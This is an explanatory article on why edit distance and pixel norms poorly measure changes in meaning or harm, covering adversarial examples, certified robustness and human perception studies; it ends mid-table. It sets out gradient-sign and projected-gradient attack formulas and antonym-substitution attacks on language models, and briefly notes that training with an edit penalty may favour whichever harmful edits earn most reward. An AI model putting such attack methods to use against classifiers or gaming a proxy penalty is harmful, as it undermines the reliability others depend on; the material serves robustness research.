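# Why edit distance and pixel norms poorly measure changes in meaning or harm

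## What do edit distance and pixel norms count, and why are they taken as signs of safety?

Edit distance and pixel norms measure how much a text, program or image has changed, regardless of what the change does. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of symbols into another. A pixel norm totals the differences between the colour values of two images.

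Edit distance and pixel norms don't measure meaning, and deleting one word can turn a warning into an invitation. Still, people often take a small change as a sign of safety, and they are often right. A one-line patch looks less risky than a rewrite, and an image that differs from the original by a fraction of a shade looks like the same image.

### Counting edits

The standard edit distance carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein. Take two sequences, a and b, and write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i symbols of a and the first j symbols of b. Reducing i symbols to nothing takes i deletions, and building j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other entry D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers, each built from a neighbouring entry:

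- D(i−1, j) + 1, the cost if the last step deletes a symbol of a;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, the cost if it inserts a symbol of b;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, the cost if it keeps a symbol or substitutes another.

Here c is 0 if the i-th symbol of a equals the j-th symbol of b, and 1 otherwise. A computer fills in the table row by row, and the last entry is the distance.

Deleting "not" from "The valve is not safe to open" gives an edit distance of 1 if the symbols are words. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edited sentence. The first three words match, so D(3, 3) = 0. Deleting "not" gives D(4, 3) = 1, and the remaining words match, so the distance stays at 1. If the symbols are characters, the same deletion counts as 4 edits, because a space is deleted with the word. Both counts are equally correct, since the definition requires a sequence of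 symbols but doesn't specify what a symbol is. Language models split text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), which can give yet another count. The permitted edits also vary. Some versions forbid substitution, so replacing a word counts as two edits instead of one. An edit distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit and the permitted edits.

"Opening the valve would be dangerous" is a faithful rewrite, new wording that keeps the meaning. Ignoring capital letters, it is six word edits from the original: insert "opening" before "the valve", then substitute three of the five remaining words and delete the other two. Dividing by the length of the longer sentence, a common way to compare texts of different lengths, gives 0.86 for the rewrite and 0.14 for the deletion. But the deletion is a reversal, a small edit that turns the statement into its opposite,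 so anyone who chose the version with the lower edit distance would choose the one that could get a worker hurt.

### Adding up pixel differences

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers often scale to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them. Subtract one image from another, value by value, and the result is a list of differences v. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the general formula for the L_p norm of such a list:

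‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest difference dominates, and L_infinity is the largest single change. L_0, which doesn't quite fit the formula, counts how many entries changed. As with text, the count depends on the unit. Carlini and Wagner count pixels for L_0, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, while others count each colour value separately.

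One change to the 224 by 224 image moves every value by 4/255, a faint shift across the whole picture. Another turns a single black pixel white.

| Change | L_0 (values) | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 150,528 | about 6.1 | about 0.016 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | about 1.7 | 1 |

The faint shift has an L_2 norm of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is three and a half times the white pixel's √3, or about 1.7. By L_infinity, the white pixel is the larger change by a factor of 64. A limit of 0.03 on L_infinity would therefore allow the shift and reject the pixel, while a limit of 2 on L_2 would allow the pixel and reject the shift. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose a single value of p. Searching for the smallest change favours large changes to a few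 pixels when p is low, and slight changes across the whole image when p is high.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating an image slightly can produce a large L_p distance, even though people can barely tell the rotated image from the original.

### Where the measures came from

Counting symbol errors began with machines. Hamming (1950) wrote *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* with large computers in mind, which must carry out many operations without a single error in the end result. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, extended the approach to lost and added symbols.

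In that setting, small changes really are harmless, because an engineer designs the code so that they can be corrected. A very simple code sends every bit three times, so the only valid blocks are 000 and 111. If noise flips one bit and 010 arrives, the receiver picks the nearest valid block, 000, which corrects the error. CircuitBread's *Error-Correcting Codes* explains that the number of errors a code can correct depends on the smallest distance between valid blocks, and that bad codes put them close together. English is a bad code in this sense. "The valve is safe to open" and "The valve is not safe to open" are both valid and differ by one word, so a reader who receives the first can't tell from the sentence alone that a "not" is missing.

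Spelling correction relies on the same assumption, although nobody designed ordinary words to differ from each other by several letters. Frederick Damerau's 1964 paper *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* assumes that a word missing from the dictionary contains at most one error: a wrong, missing or extra letter, or two adjacent letters swapped. On garbled test text, the method identified the right word for over 95 percent of such errors. It worked because most garbled words are not in the dictionary, so looking them up reveals the error.

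Pixel norms come from signal processing. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, report that this measure (the square of the L_2 distance, divided by the number of values) dominated the field for more than fifty years. It takes one multiplication and two additions per value, has no settings to tune and is easy to optimise. L_1, L_2 and L_infinity share with Levenshtein distance the properties that mathematicians require of a distance: it is zero only for identical inputs, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance by way of a third. Speed matters even more in research on attacks, where a search may have to compute the distance many times. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this point, and adds that using a norm as a proxy for human perception assumes that it comes close enough to the way people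 judge differences.

Two laboratories with the same pair of images and the same norm will get the same number, and nobody has to argue about what the picture means. That is most of the appeal. It also has a price, which Wang and Bovik spell out as four assumptions that come with any L_p norm:

- The arrangement of the pixels does not matter.
- The relation between the error and the picture does not matter.
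- The sign of each error does not matter.
- Every pixel is equally important.

They conclude that none of these holds even roughly for the way people see images. Gauss, who introduced the squared error, had already noted that it was an arbitrary way to measure actual loss.

If the distance is the same in both directions, the edit that repairs a bug is exactly the same size as the edit that introduces it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took correct solutions to 400 Python problems, damaged each in one or two places, and kept only the damaged versions that failed the tests. In 50.2 percent of cases, the working and broken programs differ by a single token. Because the study discarded harmless damage, this figure does not estimate how often one-token edits break programs, but it does show that the size of a patch does not indicate whether it fixes or breaks a program.

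### Three things a change can affect

A change to a text or image can affect what a person understands, what a model outputs, and whether anyone comes to harm. Some of the evidence on edit distance and pixel norms concerns one of these effects and some concerns another, and one effect can easily occur without the others.

Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the Levenshtein count over words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding", which counts as a single substitution even though it reverses the meaning. For the study, two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their machine transcripts. They judged whether the errors in each would have changed their understanding of the patient's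 condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. The average word error rate was 0.51, partly because the team dropped perfect transcripts and sought out some bad ones. Even so, the most common judgment was that the errors would not have changed the clinicians' understanding.

*Beyond WER* (2026), a stress test for software that writes up medical consultations, reports both word error rate and the share of dialogues in which at least one clinically relevant finding flips between present and absent, for example when "no fever" becomes "fever". It adds the second score because such a flip hardly changes the word error rate of a long consultation.

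Clinicians' judgments of harm cost more than counting edits and are less consistent. The two clinicians in the study by Ellis and colleagues initially agreed on 79 percent of the labels, whereas two people who run the same Levenshtein calculation always get the same result. The labels are also only predictions of harm, since a wrong transcript hurts nobody if a nurse calls the patient to check.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. The alteration can change the model's answer while a person sees the same picture as before. Whether the wrong answer harms anyone depends on what the model controls.

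### Safe on average, or safe in the worst case

The claim that a small change is safe can mean two things. Let d(x, x′) be the size of the change between an input x and its altered version x′, h(x, x′) the harm, and ε the size limit. The average-case claim is that few of the small changes that occur in practice do harm; formally, the expected value of h is low among those with d ≤ ε. The worst-case claim is that no change within the limit does harm; formally, the maximum of h is low over all changes with d ≤ ε.

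The valve sentence is enough to disprove the worst-case claim for text at any edit limit of one word or more. It doesn't test the average-case claim, which depends on how often such cases occur.

A frequency depends on which changes are counted and how they are weighted. Kukich (1992), a survey of spelling correction, reports a calculation by James Peterson, who applied every possible single typing error to every word on a list of 350,000. About half a percent of the results were other words on the list, which a spelling checker cannot detect. When Peterson weighted the words by how often they occur, the estimated share of undetected errors for the same list rose about thirtyfold, to almost 16 percent. The edits were no larger, but short words turn into other words more easily, and people use them more often.

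Two changes to an image can be the same size by every L_p norm and still have very different effects on a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a good reason to expect tiny changes to be harmless. An ordinary digital image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. The paper then considers a model whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is then zero, and a typical change is about εm√n for weights of similar size. For an image with 150,528 values, the chosen directions therefore move the score about 388 times as far as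 random ones typically do.

### Who relies on the inference

Robustness benchmarks for image models set a perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, which is the largest L_p change an attack may make. A model counts as robust if no change within the budget alters its answer. This test assumes that a person would still give the image its old label after any such change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses an L_infinity budget of 8/255 against models that take both images and text. The attack scores 0.067 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, but a close look reveals it on a minority of images.

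Code review relies on the average-case reading. Zhu and colleagues recommend minimal patches for the usual reasons, which are that they leave less to review, preserve the old code's design choices, and are less likely to break something that no test covers. They tested part of this by having three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of repairs to the same programs. In decided cases, the majority chose the patch with less unnecessary editing as easier to review 94.8 percent of the time and as more faithful to the original 96.9 percent of the time. This is good evidence that edit distance tracks what reviewers experience as a modest patch, but the comparison did not measure later failures, and both patches in every pair had already passed the tests.

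The inference also appears in the training of AI systems, where developers can penalise a system for each edit it makes to a text, program or image, hoping that small changes will do little damage. Experience with small edits that people make for ordinary purposes gives only limited support for this hope, because training favours whichever edits earn the most reward after the penalty, and those may not resemble a random sample of small edits.

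## Could any distance of this kind follow meaning?

No choice of unit for edit distance fixes the problem shown by the valve sentence. If some texts have a property and others lack it, then some single edit turns a text that has the property into one that lacks it.

### A flip at some single step

Let a be a text that has the property and b a text that lacks it. The property might be that the text means a valve is safe, or that running it as a program deletes files.

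1. Delete the symbols of a one at a time, then insert the symbols of b one at a time. This gives a chain of texts x_0 = a, x_1, …, x_n = b, each one edit away from the next.
2. Let x_i be the first text in the chain that lacks the property. There must be one, because b lacks it, and it can't be x_0, because a has it.
3. The text just before it, x_(i−1), therefore has the property. A single edit separates the two texts, and they differ in the property.

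So if no one-symbol edit can change whether a text has a property, then either all texts have that property or none do. The same argument applies to images if each step changes one colour value by 1/255. Any series of these steps that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog includes a step at which the picture stops counting as a cat.

The argument proves only that such a step exists. Such steps may be uncommon, and the chain may run through gibberish. If we delete "The valve is safe to open" word by word from the end, the property disappears when we delete "safe", which leaves "The valve is", a fragment nobody would act on. Finding a dangerous sentence one edit away from a harmless one takes some knowledge of English, not just the theorem. The argument is even weaker for properties that come in degrees. If a score falls from 1 to 0 over 50 edits, some edit must lower it by at least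 0.02, but no edit has to lower it by more.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a much stronger version for images. Take any rule that sorts all possible images of n by n pixels into classes. If a class holds no more than half of these images, almost every image in it can be moved out by changing a number of values proportional to n. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, their formula implies that changing at most 633 of the 150,528 values is enough to move more than 99 percent of the images in such a class out of it. This is because, with so many dimensions, most of any such set lies close to its boundary.

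But the theorem counts mostly images that look like static, because nearly all possible images do. To show that their bound is close to the best possible, Dai and Gifford use a rule that sorts images by whether their average value is above one half. A random image has an average so close to one half that about a hundred well-chosen changes typically flip its class. Under the same rule, a night photograph with an average of 0.2 would need more than 45,000 changes.

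### "Small change, small effect" as a formula

Let f give each text a score between 0 and 1, say for how dangerous it would be to follow. The hope that small changes have small effects then becomes what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. There is a constant K such that, for every pair of texts,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

With edit distance, the smallest K that works is the largest effect of any single edit. K must be at least that large because d = 1 for a single edit. That value is also enough for texts further apart, because a chain of m edits connects two texts at distance m, and the effects of those edits add up to at most K · m.

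Suppose f is a password check that returns 1 for the correct eight-character password and 0 for everything else. Changing one character of the correct password lowers the score from 1 to 0, so K = 1. The condition then allows the score to change by up to 1 per edit. But two scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so every function with scores in this range satisfies the condition.

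A parity bit, which records whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, also has K = 1, and flipping any bit of any string changes it. In the password check, nearly all small changes have no effect. With 95 printable characters there are about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character strings, and only about three in ten quadrillion of the possible one-character substitutions change the outcome. K is the same in both cases because it reflects only the worst step. How often a small change matters also depends on the starting string. If a user is about to type the correct password, any typo will make the check fail.

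Engineers can lower K for a model because they build it. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, do this for classifiers that read text character by character. They calculate a constant for each layer of the network and train the network so that the product of these constants stays at 1. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin g, fewer than g/K edits cannot change the result. On AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, they proved that the classifier was correct and that no single-character edit would change its answer for 38.80 percent of texts. For changes of up to two characters, the figure was 13.93 percent.

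These guarantees limit how much a small edit can change the model's answer, but a small edit can still reverse a sentence's meaning. "The valve is now safe to open" and "The valve is not safe to open" differ by one character. A model with a small K has to give them nearly the same score, so it is wrong about at least one of them unless its threshold falls between the two scores. Models also commonly change their answers when an edit leaves the meaning intact. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering prompts without changing their meaning, lists cases in which doubling a space changes a language model's answer from correct to wrong.

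### Alignment with the labels people give

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define exactly what it would take for a distance to follow meaning. Let O be an oracle that gives each input its true label, which in practice is the label people would give it. A distance is aligned with O if, for every input x, every x_1 with the same label as x and every x_2 with a different label,

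dist(x, x_1) < dist(x, x_2)

A distance is aligned with the oracle only if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. A single counterexample shows that word edit distance is misaligned. Suppose x is "The valve is not safe to open" and sentences are labeled by whether they call the valve safe. "Opening the valve would be dangerous" has the same label as x but is six word edits away, while "The valve is safe to open" has a different label and is only one edit away.

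Edit distance fails this test for almost any label. If a class contains at least two texts but not all texts, some text x in the class is one edit away from a text outside it. Alignment would then require every other text in the class to be less than one edit away from x, but different texts are always at least one edit apart.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the perturbation budget with ε*, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. A model that is robust only to changes smaller than ε* may still fail on inputs that lie further away but mean the same. With a budget larger than ε*, robustness requires the model to keep its old answer for an input whose true label has changed. This input is an invariance example, one where people change their answer but the model does not. For the valve sentence, ε* is one word, so any budget that covers the faithful rewrite also covers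 the reversal.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this trade-off in text. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to keep its answer when words are replaced with synonyms. They then tested it against two attacks, one that replaces any number of words with synonyms and one that replaces a single word with an antonym. The antonym attack counts as successful if the model keeps its old answer. The synonym attack's success rate fell from 36.6 percent with ordinary training to 10.6 percent, but the antonym attack's rose from 57.5 to 63.3 percent. An antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so some of the antonym attack's successes are not real errors under either kind of training. One version of training on both synonyms and antonyms brought the antonym attack's success rate down to 34.3 percent, with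 the synonym attack's at 25.7 percent.

### Why an aligned distance would solve the task

A better distance might pass the test, but Lemma 4 of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues shows that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always gives the true label, because either one can be used to build the other.

An aligned distance would give a nearest-neighbour classifier that is always right. The classifier needs one correctly labelled example from each class, and it gives a new input x the label of the nearest example. Exactly one of the examples has the same true label as x, and by the definition of alignment it is closer to x than any of the others. The published proof is longer and uses limits of infinite sequences, but the result follows directly from the definition.

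Given a perfect classifier f, we could define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Every pair with the same label is then closer than every pair with different labels, so the distance is aligned, but it is just the classifier in another form.

In the valve example, a distance that followed meaning could sort every sentence that calls the valve safe or unsafe, however strangely worded, using just one reference sentence of each kind. The distance itself would have to provide all the understanding of English this requires, and counting symbols provides none of it.

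The lemma's "as hard as" still leaves room for a distance that is right most of the time. Where a very good classifier exists, the same construction gives a very good distance. The definition also covers all inputs, so a distance that gets 99.9 percent of comparisons right still counts as misaligned, even if all its errors involve static that no camera would produce.

It also allows for local alignment, where the inequality must hold only among inputs close to x. One example per class would then not be enough to solve the task, because the examples might be too far from x for the inequality to apply. A local distance could help judge small alterations even if it could not classify anything from scratch.

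Alignment also depends on the label. If the label only records whether a sentence is in English, neither the reversal nor the rewrite changes it. Because labels are categories, an aligned distance need not reflect how bad a change is. It could be smaller for a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose than for a slightly wrong delivery date, as long as both count as errors.

### Programs that differ greatly and behave alike

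Two programs can also behave identically and still be far apart in edit distance. If a function returns the square of its input, adding a line that stores the number 7 in an unused variable doesn't change its behavior. Adding a million such lines doesn't either, but the edit distance grows to millions of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes a similar trick called padding, which adds a number and then subtracts it again, for as many numbers as desired. Every program therefore has infinitely many equivalents, with no limit on how far away they can be. A Lipschitz condition doesn't exclude this, since it limits the effect of a small change but not the size of a change that has no effect.

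Tools can strip out much of the useless code before measuring, but a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no tool can remove all of it from every program. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

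Suppose, then, that an algorithm could calculate a distance D between any two programs as an exact number, and that D were zero exactly when the two behave alike. The following steps lead to a contradiction:

1. Let q be a program that returns the square of its input. Checking whether D(p, q) = 0 would then reveal whether any given program p computes squares.
2. Take any program a and any input i. Write a new program t that first runs a on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of t's own input.
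3. If a eventually stops on i, then t computes squares and D(t, q) = 0. If a runs forever, t never returns anything and D(t, q) is not zero.
4. Calculating D(t, q) would therefore reveal whether a stops on i. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so D cannot exist.

Edit distance cannot follow meaning because it is computable. The same is true of any replacement that always finishes with an exact answer, including one based on a language model. This limit is stricter than the one in Lemma 4, which shows only that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

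The theorem doesn't rule out approximations. Running two programs on the same thousand inputs, with a time limit, and counting the disagreements gives a computable distance, but it can be zero for programs that differ on an untested input. A checker can also prove that many pairs are equivalent and return "unknown" for the rest. If programs always stop and can take only finitely many inputs, comparing every output shows whether they are equivalent, though it may take far too long.

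### The inputs that actually occur

Defenders of simple distances can accept all of this and still object that it concerns the worst case. On their view, a proxy only has to work on the inputs and changes that occur in use, so edit distance need not handle every possible string, nor a pixel norm images of static.

Measurements support this reply for images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pair of training images with different labels in each of four standard datasets. They compared the L_infinity distance between the images in each pair with the largest change that robustness researchers usually allow. The figures below exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

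| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues then prove that such gaps are enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, even if the distance isn't aligned with meaning. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives every image the label of the nearest class. An original image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

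*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues that a classifier can be robust if natural images of each class are concentrated in small, well-separated regions of image space. It suggests that an L_2 change of 0.1 is unlikely to turn a dog into a cat. This is plausible, since turning one black pixel white is a change about seventeen times as large.

But a gap between the images in a collection doesn't show that no meaningful images lie between them. For MNIST, r is about 0.37, yet people gave new labels to some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by no more than 0.3. A classifier that keeps the same label for every change up to 0.37 gets those digits wrong. That counts against the norm only if such images occur in use, as they do when someone makes them on purpose.

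Ordinary text has no comparable gap, because sentences such as "no fever" and "fever" are both common and differ by a single word. The reply then has to rest on how often small edits matter. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, estimate something close to this. They count the separate parts of a text where a change could flip its label, and give more weight to flips that plausible replacements would often produce. The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93, since any one adjective is likely to be replaced by another positive word. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, and replacing "funny" with "bleak" flips its label. Scores were mostly below three for simple tasks such as judging reviews, and substantially higher for several tasks that require reasoning, such as some tests of whether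 one sentence follows from another. This difference remained when people labelled the altered texts instead of a model. So redundancy protects some texts from small changes, but it gives the least protection where the exact claim matters.

Real revisions give the reply some support. Bronner and Monz trained a system to tell factual edits from fluency edits in document revision histories, and described edit distance as a "simple yet effective" baseline. Their system did significantly better, but the size of an edit evidently carries some information about its purpose. A larger test could use *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), for which professional journalists labelled 9,200 pairs of sentence revisions from news articles by the intention behind them, such as factual or stylistic. The test would calculate the edit distance of each pair and check how many of the smallest revisions are factual. However,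 the labels record only what the editor intended, and an editor who means only to polish a sentence can change a fact by accident.

Settling this for a particular use requires a sample of the changes that occur there and judges who assess their effects without seeing the distances. The share of changes that are harmful can then be compared within and beyond the size limit. If the two shares are equal, knowing whether a change is within the limit does not help predict harm, even if both shares are low. Showing that harm is very rare takes a large sample. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand small edits does harm, one would have to check about 3,000 and find no harm in any of them.

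Even if most small edits are harmless, a small distance does not rule out harm when someone is searching for a harmful edit. A text of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, allows about a million single-word substitutions. If one in a thousand is harmful, a random substitution will probably be safe, but an attacker needs to find only one of about a thousand harmful ones.

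## How can two pixel changes of equal size have such different effects?

Fooling an image classifier takes only a calculation, unlike reversing a sentence's meaning, which takes some knowledge of the language. The calculated change to the pixels can be the same size, by every L_p norm, as random noise that doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

### The direction of a change

The weighted-sum model that Goodfellow and colleagues used can choose one label when the score is above zero and another when it is below. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the perturbation budget lets each value move by 4/255. If every value moves by that amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move adds only about 0.00016 to the score, but together they add 23.6. If every value moves by the same amount but up or down at random, the score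 typically changes by about 0.06.

Both changes move every value by exactly 4/255, so they are the same size by every L_p norm. They differ in direction. Write w for the list of weights and v for the list of pixel differences. The score then changes by

w · v = ‖w‖₂ × ‖v‖₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Here ‖v‖₂, the L_2 norm of the change, is about 6.1, and ‖w‖₂ is about 3.9. The cosine is 1 for the change that follows the weights and typically about 1/388 for the random one. So the size of a change sets an upper limit on its effect, but the actual effect can be anything from zero to that limit. A change at right angles to w leaves the score exactly where it was, even if the change is enormous.

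Suppose the unaltered image scores 5. Moving every value against the weights by 1/255, a single step in an ordinary digital image, lowers the score by 5.9 and flips the label. Random noise four times as strong has less than one chance in a billion trillion of lowering the score by even 0.6. A tester could try random noise for years without learning how close the label is to flipping.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap in neural networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 89.4 percent of attacked digits wrong. Training on digits with random noise lowered that error rate only to 86.2 percent, while training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9 percent.

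### Calculating an attack

A deep network has no single list of weights, but software can calculate how its loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse, would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. This list of slopes is the gradient. The gradient-sign attack moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The projected-gradient attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

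x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this as the standard benchmark attack.

The projection Π has to limit the total change from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a published attack that instead limited each round's change from the previous round's result. Each round stayed within 8/255, but there were up to 20 rounds, so the total change could reach 160/255. In one example it reached 83/255, which is easily visible.

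Recalculating helps because the slopes change along the way. The linear account assumes that a network behaves like one linear function between an image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks depart from a straight line, more often in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The figure of 23.6 therefore applies to the simple classifier, not to a deep network. However, attacks that use only the slope at the starting image do fool deep networks, so it still holds that tiny changes add up when their directions are coordinated.

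Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to such attacks. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained one to distinguish 200 kinds of bird. It correctly classified 73.7 percent of unaltered photographs, but only 0.15 percent after an attack limited to 1/255.

Developers can improve on this with adversarial training, training the model on attacked images with their original labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four high-performing models trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The test used 1,000 of the photographs and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an L_infinity budget of 4/255.

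| Model | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

On the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues had 46 percent accuracy under attack. A model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.7 percent. The tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

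All of these scores count an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original image. Adversarial training relies on the same rule. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as

min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change δ within the permitted set S, and the outer part adjusts the model's settings θ to reduce the average damage. The label y never changes, so if S allows changes large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, the formula trains the model to classify the resulting 5 as a 3.

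### What people notice

For people, too, the effect of a change depends on more than its size. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any L_p norm matches what people can see. It also reviewed 32 attack papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them simply because other papers did.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could step back to the original to compare. In four attention checks, the photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point on all four checks.

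For each photograph there were ten kinds of change, or directions. Two came from the gradient-sign and projected-gradient attacks. In the other eight, every affected value moved by the same amount, but the directions differed in three ways:

- how many values changed: 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203;
- whether only red changed, or all three colours;
- whether the altered pixels formed a rectangle in the middle, lay scattered as dots or surrounded the animal's eyes.

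This design can test every L_p norm at once. If s values each change by an amount a, the L_p norm of the change is a × s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s and a are the same size by every L_p norm. If one of these norms determined what people notice, they should notice both changes at the same a.

In the cat image, people needed a median change of 62 (on a scale from 0 to 255) to notice 288 altered red values when the altered pixels were scattered dots, but 37 when they were around the eyes. If the two kinds of change were equally noticeable, a gap this large would turn up in about one experiment in 100,000. In the panda image, the median was 57.5 for scattered dots in which only red changed, but 31 when the same number of values changed in a third as many pixels, with all three colours changing in each.

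Changing more of a picture sometimes made the change harder to see. On the panda, the median threshold was 6 for a large square in the middle and 9.5 for the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

They also tested each of the common norms and rejected them all. People noticed the projected-gradient attack on the macaw at a median L_2 norm of about 1,049, but they noticed a loss of contrast, made by moving dark values up and bright values down by the same amount, only at about 4,402. For L_1, two thresholds on the panda differed by a factor of about 120. For L_infinity, many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at the maximum of 128, while the typical participant noticed a change of 12 to a large square on the cat.

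The L_3 norm, which hardly anyone uses, came closest to the data, though its thresholds still varied a good deal. A norm can fail a test of exact equality and still be good enough for some purposes. An engineer could set a cautious limit to allow for the factor of 1.7 between the two thresholds on the cat, but a factor of 120 is much harder to handle. The study used only three photographs, and its participants could look back at the original, which someone checking images for tampering usually can't do.

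Redgrave and Czajka ran a test closer to that situation, showing 330 people one bird photograph at a time and asking whether someone had altered it. The participants had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for. They rarely spotted attacks limited to 1/255, the level at which the ordinary bird classifier got almost everything wrong. They spotted most attacks at 4/255 and more than 80 percent at 8/255. Visibility also depends on the attack and the picture. The attack on vision-language models described earlier also used 8/255, but it was noticeable on close inspection in only a minority of images.

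### When people change their answer

People can notice that a picture is noisy and still see the same object in it. A robustness score can therefore still be valid when the noise is visible, as long as people would give the picture its original label.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label digits and small photographs. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a model, and some saw images altered within the same limits to fool people as well. When about 4 percent of a digit's pixels (roughly 31 of 784) were changed to fool people too, participants named the original digit only 3 percent of the time. Sharif and colleagues note that this does not mean people would notice the changes made by earlier attacks. An attack aimed at a model may never produce an image that fools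 people, even if the limit permits one.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested how robust models handle such images. Their program took an MNIST digit, found the closest digit of a different class after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

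| L_infinity limit | Relabelled, made by program | Relabelled, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
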